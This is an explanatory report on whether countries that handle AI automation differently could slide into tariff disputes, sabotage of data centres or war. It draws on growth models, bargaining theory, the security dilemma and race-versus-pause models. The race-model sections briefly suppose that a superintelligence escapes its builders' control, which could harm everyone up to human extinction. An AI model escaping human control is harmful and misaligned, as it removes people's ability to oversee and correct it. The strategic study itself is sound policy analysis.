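# Conflict Between Countries That Respond Differently to AI Automation: Trade, Economic Pressure and Computing Power

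## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

AI automation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to do work that people would otherwise do for pay. It includes software that answers customers or writes code, and AI-controlled robots. Governments are responding differently. Some want firms to adopt it as fast as possible, while others want to protect the workers whose jobs it threatens. They also differ over who should receive the income from automation, what to tax, and whether to buy or sell the technology across borders. Economists and scholars of international relations have begun to ask whether these differences could lead to conflict, from tariff disputes to war.

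The usual precedent is the Industrial Revolution. For centuries before it, most economies grew at a similarly slow rate. The industrialising countries then pulled ahead of the rest, which historians call the Great Divergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the US Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI will bring a second one. The council advises the president, and its paper ends with his administration's measures for keeping the United States ahead, so the US government hopes for the gap that worries other governments.

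### What automation changes

The economist Anton Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, sets out the change with two short formulas. In an industrial economy,

Y = A F(K, L)

where Y is output, A is the state of technology, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is human labour, and F is the rule that turns the two inputs into output. Firms can keep adding capital, but nobody can quickly add workers. Labour is therefore the scarce input, and wages rise as technology improves. Output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, and wages have risen roughly in step.

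Now suppose that AI can do all the cognitive work that people can do, which is the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that robots can do the physical work. The formula becomes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines, meaning computing power and robots. Everything turns on the plus sign. A machine is now a perfect substitute for a worker, and unlike workers, machines can multiply as fast as factories turn them out. Output loses its old brake, while wages fall as the machines pile up.

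Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled this idea in several scenarios. If there are always some tasks that only people do, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages keep pace. If machines can do everything within twenty years, wages rise for a while, then collapse before automation is complete, and growth settles at 18 percent a year. In another scenario, a burst of automation lowers wages, which recover later as capital accumulates and labour becomes scarce again. These scenarios aren't forecasts, but they show that wages can fall while output grows, which is one reason two sensible governments might respond differently to the same technology.

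Governments also have some room to choose. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which measures the tasks machines could take on in each country, puts 45 to 55 percent of these exposed tasks in a middle category, where employers could organise them either to cut labour or to support the people who stay involved.

### Compute

Much of the M in Korinek's formula is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It requires specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the electricity that both consume. Developers train a model before releasing it, but running the model takes compute for as long as people use it, so a country that wants AI to do the work of millions of employees needs a large supply of compute every day.

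The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. By its count, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of that stock at the end of the year, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The count misses some chips and covers only ownership, and the owners may keep their chips in other countries or rent them to others. A handful of firms in a few countries also control production of the most advanced chips. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), projects that they will use about 950 by 2030, or around 3 percent of world demand.

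### Why one country's policy reaches another

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms competing to automate. Each firm has a reason to replace workers, even though the race leaves both workers and owners worse off. A tax on automation could correct this in a closed economy, but the paper concedes that in an open one, a tax in one country alone could push adoption offshore. It suggests agreements among several countries or a charge at the border, like those some governments use in carbon policy. Such a charge may look much like a tariff to the country on the other side of the border.

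The leak would be more serious if production could move more easily between countries. Today a factory needs workers nearby, and workers rarely move in large numbers. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) raises the possibility that advanced AI and robotics will make factories less dependent on local workers, so that production shifts toward whichever country regulates least. Governments might respond by setting targets for how much of their supply must be produced domestically. The paper describes this scenario as far from certain, and much work, such as nursing and plumbing, has to be done where the customer is.

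A national government can tax the winners from automation and compensate the losers. Korinek points out that no established institution does this on a large scale between countries, and that poorer countries often depend on exporting the labour-intensive goods that automation would make cheap to produce elsewhere.

A larger economy also makes a country more powerful, because its government can pay for a larger army and has more to offer other countries or withhold from them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), the countries that gain most from AI will be better able to shape the balance of power, but none can do so alone because the supply chains for AI run through too many countries.

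### Four choices and three stylised policies

Of the choices countries make about AI, the pace of adoption gets the most attention. Countries that lead in developing AI do not always lead in using it. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Microsoft estimate that the United States, home to many of the leading developers, ranked only twenty-fourth in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025. Licensing rules, liability law and unions slow adoption in some places. How much growth a country loses by adopting AI slowly is disputed. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a modelling study for the research organisation RAND, compared economies that use AI only as a tool with economies where autonomous AI agents do research. Where agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, growth was at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045. This result depends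 on AI automating discovery itself, one of the most contested assumptions in the economics of AI.

Who gets the gains from AI automation is a separate question from how fast a country automates. Korinek expects that if governments leave this to the market, the benefits will go mainly to the owners of capital and of the AI systems. A government can instead take public stakes in AI companies, or tax them and pay every citizen an income. The owners may also live abroad, so a country that rents all its AI from foreign companies could automate quickly while much of the income goes to other countries.

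Taxation and job protection are linked because most governments now raise a good part of their revenue from taxing wages. Korinek expects governments to shift toward taxing capital, including AI-related assets, or AI-generated activity. They can also make dismissal harder or guarantee jobs. In a US survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that 57 percent of the public supported a job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of economists. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that countries with more protective labour markets may gain productivity more slowly but suffer less upheaval.

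Openness to foreign technology covers whether a government lets its firms rely on foreign models and foreign-owned data centres, and whether it lets its own companies sell theirs abroad. Buying from abroad is usually quicker and cheaper than building at home, but the seller's government could later cut off the supply.

Three stylised policies combine these choices in different ways.

| | Fast and market-led | State-directed | Protective |
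|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of adoption | As fast as firms find it profitable | Fast in the sectors the government picks | Slow where jobs are at risk |
| Who receives the gains | Owners of AI companies and other capital | The state and the firms it backs | Workers who keep their jobs, and the public through taxes |
| Tax and job protection | Light taxes on AI, few limits on dismissal | Subsidies for favoured industries, case-by-case handling of layoffs | Taxes on AI or compute, strict limits on dismissal |
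| Foreign technology | Open, except where security intervenes | Domestic wherever possible | Open on conditions, such as local rules or taxes |

No government's response to AI automation fits a single category. A country can adopt AI quickly and then redistribute heavily, for instance, and a state-directed economy may strongly protect some workers while automating the jobs of others.

### From trade disputes to war

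Conflicts between countries vary in severity. The mildest is a trade dispute, in which governments raise tariffs or place taxes and rules on each other's companies. Sanctions and export controls come next. A tariff makes foreign goods more expensive, whereas an export control is meant to deny a rival something it needs, such as advanced chips. Sabotage is more severe and means deliberate damage short of open fighting, such as a cyberattack on a data centre or tampering with equipment on its way to a customer. War, the most severe, is the open use of armed force.

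The higher rungs are harder to undo. A parliament can repeal a tariff in a week, but it cannot reverse the bombing of a chip factory. Governments can skip rungs, and most trade disputes stay at the bottom. An attack on AI infrastructure does not prove that AI caused the fighting. The IEA notes that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones, but they may do so simply because the buildings are valuable, in a war that began over something else. *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that governments fearing for their economic model and security might strike first, by anything "from sabotage and tariffs to all-out war". His argument is about how leaders might react to a technology that does not yet exist in the form he describes.

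On one influential account, the upper rungs are possible because nobody stands above states to stop them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* explains that the word refers to the lack of a common authority to make and enforce rules, rather than to chaos, and that each state must therefore look after its own survival. If a government promises never to use its AI lead against a neighbour and later changes its mind, the neighbour has no remedy comparable to suing a company for breach of contract.

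Kenneth Waltz, whose 1979 book gave this idea its best-known modern form, argued that it leaves states unsure of one another's intentions and worried that others will gain more from cooperation than they do, even when everyone benefits. Both worries apply easily to AI. Other scholars accept the premise but doubt the conclusion. Robert Keohane used game theory to show that self-interested states can still come to see their interests more broadly by trading and working through shared institutions. Alexander Wendt went further, writing that "anarchy is what states make of it." He argued that whether two countries treat each other as enemies depends on how they have come to see each other, which can change.

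### Two countries, twenty years

Suppose countries A and B start with economies of the same size. A lets firms automate as fast as they like and grows by 8 percent a year, while B protects jobs and grows by 2 percent. After t years, A's economy is (1.08/1.02)^t times the size of B's.

| | A | B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| After 10 years | 216 | 122 | 1.8 |
| After 20 years | 466 | 149 | 3.1 |

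B's economy is about 50 percent larger than it was at the start, and its workers may well prefer their situation to that of workers in A, where wages could fall despite fast growth. B's policy might be defensible if judged only by living standards at home. The last column shows the problem. Suppose each country spends 2 percent of its output on its armed forces. After twenty years, B would have to spend 6.3 percent to match A's budget.

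The 8 percent figure is high by most estimates. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed in February 2026, expected US growth of about 2.5 percent a year, or 3.5 percent if AI progress is rapid. Their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 in the rapid case was 1 to 7 percent. They were comparing two futures for one country rather than two policies, but the same arithmetic applies. If A grew at 3.5 percent and B at 2.5 percent, A's economy would be only 1.2 times as large as B's after twenty years. If A were Korinek's fully automated economy, growing at 18 percent, and B grew at 2 percent, A's would be 18 times as large. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. The example's 8 percent is therefore above the central forecasts but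 below the highest ones, and much of the disagreement about conflict is disagreement about which growth forecast to believe.

It also holds both growth rates fixed for two decades, but B could buy or copy A's technology and start to catch up. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines whether an early lead in AGI lasts or fades.

If the gap did open, B's government might fear that its best companies would leave, or that A would one day dictate terms. It could drop its job protections and race to catch up. It could put tariffs on A's machine-made goods, look for allies, or try to damage A's data centres while the two countries are still close to equal. A's government might expect theft or sabotage from B and cut off B's access to chips as a precaution, which B could easily take as the first hostile move. Or the two might go on trading, with B buying cheap AI services from A and complaining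 about them.

Four views of international politics lead to different expectations about conflict between A and B. The first is that the speed of the shift in power is the danger, because A cannot commit to not exploiting its future strength, so B's leaders may prefer to fight early. The second is that the two governments are in a race neither wants, because each responds to the steps the other takes to protect itself as if they were threats. The third, more economic view is that the outcome depends on who controls compute, since a state that can withhold chips or data centres can extract concessions without using military force. The fourth and most optimistic view is that trade makes conflict costly for both countries, and that automation will spread slowly enough for their governments to adjust.

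## The view that sudden shifts in power lead to war

Thucydides, an Athenian general of the fifth century BC, wrote a history of the long war between Athens and Sparta. He described the grievances of both sides, but he thought the real cause, which neither liked to admit, was that Athens had grown powerful and its growth frightened Sparta. Sparta, the established power, voted for war.

### Power transition theory

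The political scientist A. F. K. Organski turned this into a general theory in *World Politics* (1958). He described a hierarchy in which a dominant state sets rules that suit it. He argued that peace holds while that state is far ahead, and that the danger comes when a large, dissatisfied challenger draws level. This was nearly the opposite of what many scholars believed, which was that peace depends on balance because no state attacks a rival of equal strength. In Organski's account, challengers rise because countries industrialise at different times and speeds, so one can gain on another without conquering anything. The worry about countries A and B is close to this, with automation in place of industrialisation.

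Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a leading state in decline can raise more money and soldiers, give up some commitments abroad, or attack its challenger before it grows stronger. He thought attacking would often seem the most attractive choice. Scholars call this preventive war, a war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The usual example is Germany in 1914, whose generals expected Russia's army to be too strong for them within about three years, though historians still disagree about how much this contributed to the war. But the United States overtook Britain around 1900 and the two did not fight.

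These accounts explain why a declining state would be afraid. They don't explain why it would fight instead of making a deal.

### Why war is a puzzle

James Fearon put the problem in its modern form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so both sides could do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and the fighting would destroy 30 percent of the territory's value. Going to war is worth 0.6 × 70 = 42 to the first state and 0.4 × 70 = 28 to the second. Any peaceful split that gives the first state between 42 and 72 leaves both better off than fighting. If the first state becomes stronger, the terms should move in its favour, so a change in power isn't enough to cause a war.

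The AI policy writer Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the two explanations for war that Fearon thought most important. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate both, so the two may never agree on how a war would turn out. AI could make this worse. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that governments can count planes and missiles but have no reliable way to measure what an AI system adds to a rival's power, so both might go to war expecting to win.

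The other answer is a commitment problem, which links war to shifts in power. Both sides can see a deal today that they prefer to war, but the side that is getting stronger can't bind itself to honour the deal once it is stronger. Fearon noted that the declining state may fight to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

### The condition for war, step by step

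A short calculation shows how large the shift must be to lead to war. Suppose the thing in dispute yields a benefit of 1 every year. The declining state would win a war with probability p this year and p − Δ in any later year. War permanently destroys a share d of the benefit, and the winner keeps the rest. This year has weight 1 − δ and all later years together have weight δ, where δ is between 0 and 1.

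If the declining state fights now, it can expect

p(1 − d)

The rising state wants to avoid this, so it makes an offer. The most it can give this year is everything, a benefit of 1. Next year it is stronger, and it has no reason to give the declining state more than that state could then win by fighting, which is (p − Δ)(1 − d). The best peaceful offer is therefore worth

(1 − δ) + δ(p − Δ)(1 − d)

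A promise to stay generous would be worth more, but under anarchy nobody can enforce it. The declining state fights if the first expression is larger than the second. Collecting terms gives

δΔ(1 − d) > (1 − δ)(1 − p(1 − d))

The left side is what the declining state loses later by keeping the peace now. The right side is the most that the rising state can pay it today, beyond what a war would bring this year. War comes when the future loss is too big for any payment today to cover. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that large, rapid shifts of this kind underlie many seemingly different explanations of war.

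If p = 0.6, δ = 0.9 and d = 0.3, the right side is 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.058 and the left side is 0.63Δ, so war follows if Δ is above 0.092, or about 9 percentage points. The next table repeats the calculation for wars of different destructiveness and for a government that cares more about the future.

| Share destroyed by war (d) | Smallest shift that leads to war, δ = 0.9 | The same, δ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
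| 0.05 | 5 points | 1 point |
| 0.3 | 9 points | 3 points |
| 0.5 | 16 points | 4 points |
| 0.8 | 49 points | 14 points |
| 0.9 | No possible shift | 29 points |

The bottom row stands for something like nuclear war. With δ = 0.9, a state's chance of winning would have to fall by 104 points before the state would fight, and a state with a 60 percent chance has only 60 points to lose. This is how the model represents nuclear deterrence. But a more patient government would still fight over a sudden loss of 29 points, because it gives more weight to the bad years to come.

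Whether a shift in power leads to war depends as much on its speed as on its size. At δ = 0.9 and d = 0.3, a fall of 20 points in a single year leads to war. If the same fall comes in four yearly steps of 5 points, no step is large enough to cause war, because the rising state can offer another year's benefits each time.

### Countries A and B again

The same arithmetic applies to the two countries from the introduction, which start equal and then grow at 8 percent (A) and 2 percent (B). A crude assumption is that each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output. B's chance then falls from 50 percent to 48.6 percent in the first year, a loss of 1.4 points. With δ = 0.9 and d = 0.3, B would need to lose about 10 points in a year before it preferred to fight. If A grew at 18 percent, as in Korinek's fully automated economy, B would lose 3.6 points. That is still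 too little at δ = 0.9, but if B's government is more patient, with δ = 0.97, the threshold drops to 2.9 points and B attacks.

Under most growth forecasts, the gap between a country that automates and one that protects jobs would open too slowly to cause a war in this way. The argument is stronger if AI also produces an abrupt military advantage, or growth far faster than any in history. Whether an early lead could grow that much is a separate dispute.

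Some authors expect abrupt change. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), describes a state attacking a rival to stop the rival's AI from making the state's defences obsolete or opening a "massive gap in economic growth rates." He thinks the usual reassurances are weaker for AI because the nuclear powers had years to work out how to live with each other's weapons, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. By contrast, Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that militaries at war adapt to each other quickly, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve on the battlefield, and that the advantage of moving first is easy to overstate.

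### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known application of this logic to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state tried to be the first to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

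Under their proposal, leaders might escalate to attacking data centres with conventional weapons if milder forms of sabotage failed, and in dire circumstances they might threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *on the rationality of deterring asi*, praised the paper for stating this so openly. Hendrycks and his co-authors think strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary.

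In the model, sabotage is a war that destroys very little. If a cyberattack destroys only 5 percent of what is at stake, the shift in power needed to justify it drops from 9 points to 5. The threshold for using force is therefore lower than it would be for an invasion, which helps make the threat believable. Deterrence works only if the leading state expects the attack and holds back; otherwise, the low threshold leads to an attack.

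Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is believable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. An AI model that has just become dangerous may look much like the one before it, whereas a nuclear test is hard to hide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists the difficulty of detecting AI among critics' objections.

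Such ideas now reach people close to government. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, whose lead author is the former White House official Jacob Stokes. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes lists infiltration and cyberattacks among a country's options if its rival gets to AGI first, and suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He puts bombs and missiles last, as the option with the greatest risk of escalation. Despite the headline, the passages TechRadar quotes are closer to a ranking of options by danger than a recommendation to bomb.

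*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that any country's chip plants or power grid could become a target once others label them a strategic threat. The editorial doesn't reveal what China's leaders would do, but it shows how a paper about preventing a dangerous lead can look like a plan of attack to the other side.

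### What must be true of AI

For AI to lead to war in this way, the shift in power must be large and fast, the state losing ground must see it coming, force must be able to stop it, and the war must leave something worth having. Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through a similar list in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that their variables are the nature of the expected shift, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The simple model leaves out the last variable and assumes the stronger state will use all its strength, but a government that trusts its neighbour has less reason to fear the neighbour's growth.

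**Whether leaders expect the shift.** Leaders act on what they believe, and they may not believe in the shift until it has happened. Rendall and his co-authors think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while nobody has experience of it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that influential people in China appeared more sceptical than Americans that today's language models could be scaled up to superintelligence. However, the paper expects China to follow American projects closely and doubts that the United States could prevent this. Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark notes that this puts people who warn about AI in an awkward position, because persuading a government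 that AGI will change everything could also persuade it to attack.

Bombing a rival's project may only delay it. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq went on to pursue a bomb in secret. An AI project may be harder to set back, since copies of a model fit on hard drives and the researchers would still know how to train another. Rendall and his co-authors think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme.

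Both doubts can be added to the model. Suppose leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that the shift will happen and a 50 percent chance that war would stop it. Suppose also that a failed war would leave them no worse off than peace. The gain from fighting is then only a quarter as large, so the shift needed rises from 9 points to about 37. These doubts are probably the strongest reason to think preventive war over AI unlikely, and they don't depend on nuclear weapons. They would weaken if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves and ran in a few large, exposed data centres. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve less.

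Nuclear weapons are the other main objection, and Fearon himself has pressed it hardest. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he argues that a state without AGI remains too dangerous to invade if it can destroy some of the attacker's cities. His example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China or South Korea, but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side tended to win. Now it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

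Nuclear weapons raise d, the destruction that a war would cause. They also shrink Δ, the shift in power, because a rival's faster growth then does little to change who would prevail in a conflict over a vital interest. The second effect matters more, because a patient government might still fight at d = 0.9 if the shift were large enough.

To end nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys all of a rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike has thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse, and the target can add decoys, keep its command systems off any network, or hide weapons in the oceans or even inside the attacker's country. He accepts that AGI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them. This exception is large because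 most countries have no nuclear weapons and rely on allies or on being left alone.

Rendall and his co-authors are less reassured, because even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. They also suggest that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to expect one outcome over another.

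### Who would strike, and when

The leader may be more tempted to attack than the follower, although the usual story has the follower attacking. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and found the probability of war low in absolute terms, but they judged that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They reached the same finding in the later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In the model, the stronger state is also more easily tempted. With δ = 0.9 and d = 0.3, a state with a 90 percent chance of winning fights over an expected loss of 6 points, while one with a 30 percent chance fights only over a loss of 12 or 13. The strong state already expects to get most of what is at stake, so its rival has little extra to offer it. In the two-country example, A might attack as B began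 to catch up.

The closest historical case is evidence against this view. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans called for a war to keep it that way, but their government let the Soviet Union become a nuclear power. One case proves little, and the Soviet army in Europe gave the United States good reason to be cautious.

Burdette later wrote *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* with three RAND colleagues, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak. One of the six ways is preventive war. Another, more directly relevant to automation policy, is that a government facing unrest because AI has disrupted its economy might seek a conflict abroad. The four researchers consider all six unlikely to set off a major war, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons still discourage aggression.

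Rendall and his co-authors share many of these doubts. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think the Cuban missile crisis shows that a government may risk nuclear war to avoid a decisive disadvantage. They think a government would be most likely to do this if its rival's AI were clearly improving at an explosive rate. They also worry that an AI race could turn a Taiwan crisis that began for other reasons into a war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China already dispute its status.

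## The view that rivals are pushed into a race neither wants

Two governments can become dangerous to each other even when both would rather be left alone. One takes a step to make itself safer, which worries the other, and the other's response worries the first. Preventive war, by contrast, begins when a government decides to attack.

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, named this the security dilemma. Under anarchy, groups fear attack, so they gather power. That makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours prepare for the worst. Herz called this a "vicious circle" because no group ever feels entirely safe.

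### When the dilemma is strong and when it is weak

The security dilemma does not make states fight constantly. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked "why are we not all dead?" and answered that the dilemma is much stronger at some times than at others, depending largely on two things.

One is the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Waiting is then risky, and even a peaceful state has a reason to strike first. The other is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A line of forts can't be used to invade, so a neighbour needn't worry much about it. A navy's purpose is harder to judge. Britain needed one to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also raid Germany's coast and cut off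 its colonies.

Together these give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides can often be safe at once |
| **Preparations look different** | Attack may pay, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and others get a warning | Safest |

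Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, and that most of history belongs in the top right.

It is hard to tell whether a country is building computing power for civilian or military use. An operator can use the same data centre to analyse hospital scans in the morning, schedule a factory in the afternoon and help design a weapon overnight, just by loading different software. Jervis noted that a new transport link alarms other states more if it has no commercial value, because its purpose must then be military. Nearly every data centre has commercial value, which may make any one of them less alarming but also means that a rival learns very little by looking at the building.

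Jervis thought countries could partly avoid such a race with nuclear weapons. Missiles on submarines were of little use for destroying the other side's submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Data centres have no obvious equivalent, unless outsiders can verify what the chips are computing.

Whether AI favours attack is less clear. Jervis argued that nuclear weapons work much like a strong defence, because the attacker would be destroyed in turn. If they continue to work this way, as Fearon expects, the nuclear powers are in the top right of the table, while countries without such weapons have less protection. Leaders' beliefs about whether attack has the advantage also matter, even when they are wrong. In 1914 most leaders acted on the belief that it did, but trenches and machine guns favoured defence.

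Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic about cases where defence has the advantage. All states, peaceful or not, then acquire defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove its motives. A government that wants its data centres only for hospitals may be unable to prove this without making large concessions.

### From weapons to jobs

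The same logic can apply to automation. A government that wants to protect jobs may still automate because it fears falling behind a rival that does. The firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* can't end a similar race by bargaining. Their government can stop it with a tax, but no higher authority can impose one on competing governments.

A payoff table shows when rivals are pushed into a race neither wants. The numbers are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first. Automating also lowers a country's payoff by c, which stands for unrest, accidents and any other problems the government would have to deal with at home.

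| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − c |
| **A automates** | 4 − c, 0 | 2 − c, 2 − c |

If c is below 1, each government does better by automating, whatever the other does. With c = 0.5, automating gives a government 3.5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1.5 instead of 0 if its rival automates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both automate and get 1.5 each, though both would have got 3 if both had held back.

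If c is between 1 and 2, a government no longer gains by automating alone, but it still does worse by holding back if its rival automates. With c = 1.5, a government whose rival holds back gets 3 for holding back too and 2.5 for automating. If the rival automates, it gets 0.5 for automating too and 0 for holding back. Jervis compares this kind of situation to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. All the hunters would rather catch the stag together, but one who expects another to chase a rabbit will chase one too.

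If a government thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability q, restraint is worth 3q and automating is worth 2 − c + 2q, so restraint is better when q is above 2 − c. At c = 1.2, the government must be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will restrain itself. At c = 1.8, it must be more than 20 percent sure.

If c is above 2 for a country, restraint is its best choice whatever the other country does. But costs may differ between the two, so one may automate while the other holds back. For example, if c is 0.5 in A and 2.5 in B, A automates and gets 3.5, while B holds back and gets 0.

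Governments have made similar comparisons. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It ranked the outcomes if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. In the last case, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be "no better off". The memo left out the possibility that neither would build.

### Will limits collapse or hold?

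Two recent works reach opposite conclusions about restraint, and the difference comes down largely to c.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect agreements to fail. A government can sign one and continue the restricted work through a classified programme or private companies. Each country benefits from the others' caution but would rather not be cautious itself. Elections bring in leaders who drop what their predecessors agreed. They are writing about safety agreements, but limits on automation would face the same problems.

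The c in the table is the cost to the government, so mass unemployment may not make it large enough to hold governments back. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate of a 33 percent chance that wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years, but they also argue that people who lose their economic value lose political influence with it. If they are right, c could fall even as the harm to workers grows.

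Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of what it has built, and everyone suffers. They call the cost of that C, measured against a safe win worth 1. For two equally capable states, pausing becomes the best reply to a rival that pauses once

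C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

and the best reply even to a rival that races once

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

Here W is the advantage of winning, from 0 to 1, and s = 0.85 is the chance that a racing winner keeps control. B is the boost from racing and equals (1 − s)/σ. A higher σ makes the outcome depend more on luck.

| Equally capable rivals | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
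|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, little luck (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When C is between the two figures, the outcome depends on whether the rivals trust each other, as in the stag hunt. Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction will probably put C far above 9.

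The results change when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike (with W = 1 and σ = 0.1), it pauses once C passes about 1.4, whatever its rival does, but the follower keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader's caution gives the follower a chance to win, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

Their argument doesn't transfer easily to ordinary automation. An out-of-control superintelligence would harm the leaders who built it along with everyone else. Unemployment gradually harms some people in one country, while the owners of the machines may do very well. But a country that protects its workers avoids at least some of the harm even if its rival doesn't, whereas a country that pauses work on superintelligence can still suffer from its rival's mistake. That risk makes unilateral restraint harder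 in their model. If the harm fell only on the state that caused it, the 8.9 in the table would drop to about 3.2.

Roussel and colleagues also think that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very harmful. Their evidence includes the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the AI safety institutes that followed, and President Biden's executive order of the same year. President Trump has since rescinded that order, which Grey and Segerie use as their example of how elections undo cooperation. The remaining evidence shows that governments are worried enough to hold summits and fund research, but these are much smaller steps than giving up a lead.

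### What rivals know about each other

Governments also have to guess how far along their rivals are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that whether knowing more makes everyone safer depends on the kind of race.

In their model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has some level of research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. If the winner has skimped on safety, its use of the technology may cause a disaster that hurts both states. If there is no disaster, the loser gets less the more hostile the two states are. The model also includes decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance leads to victory.

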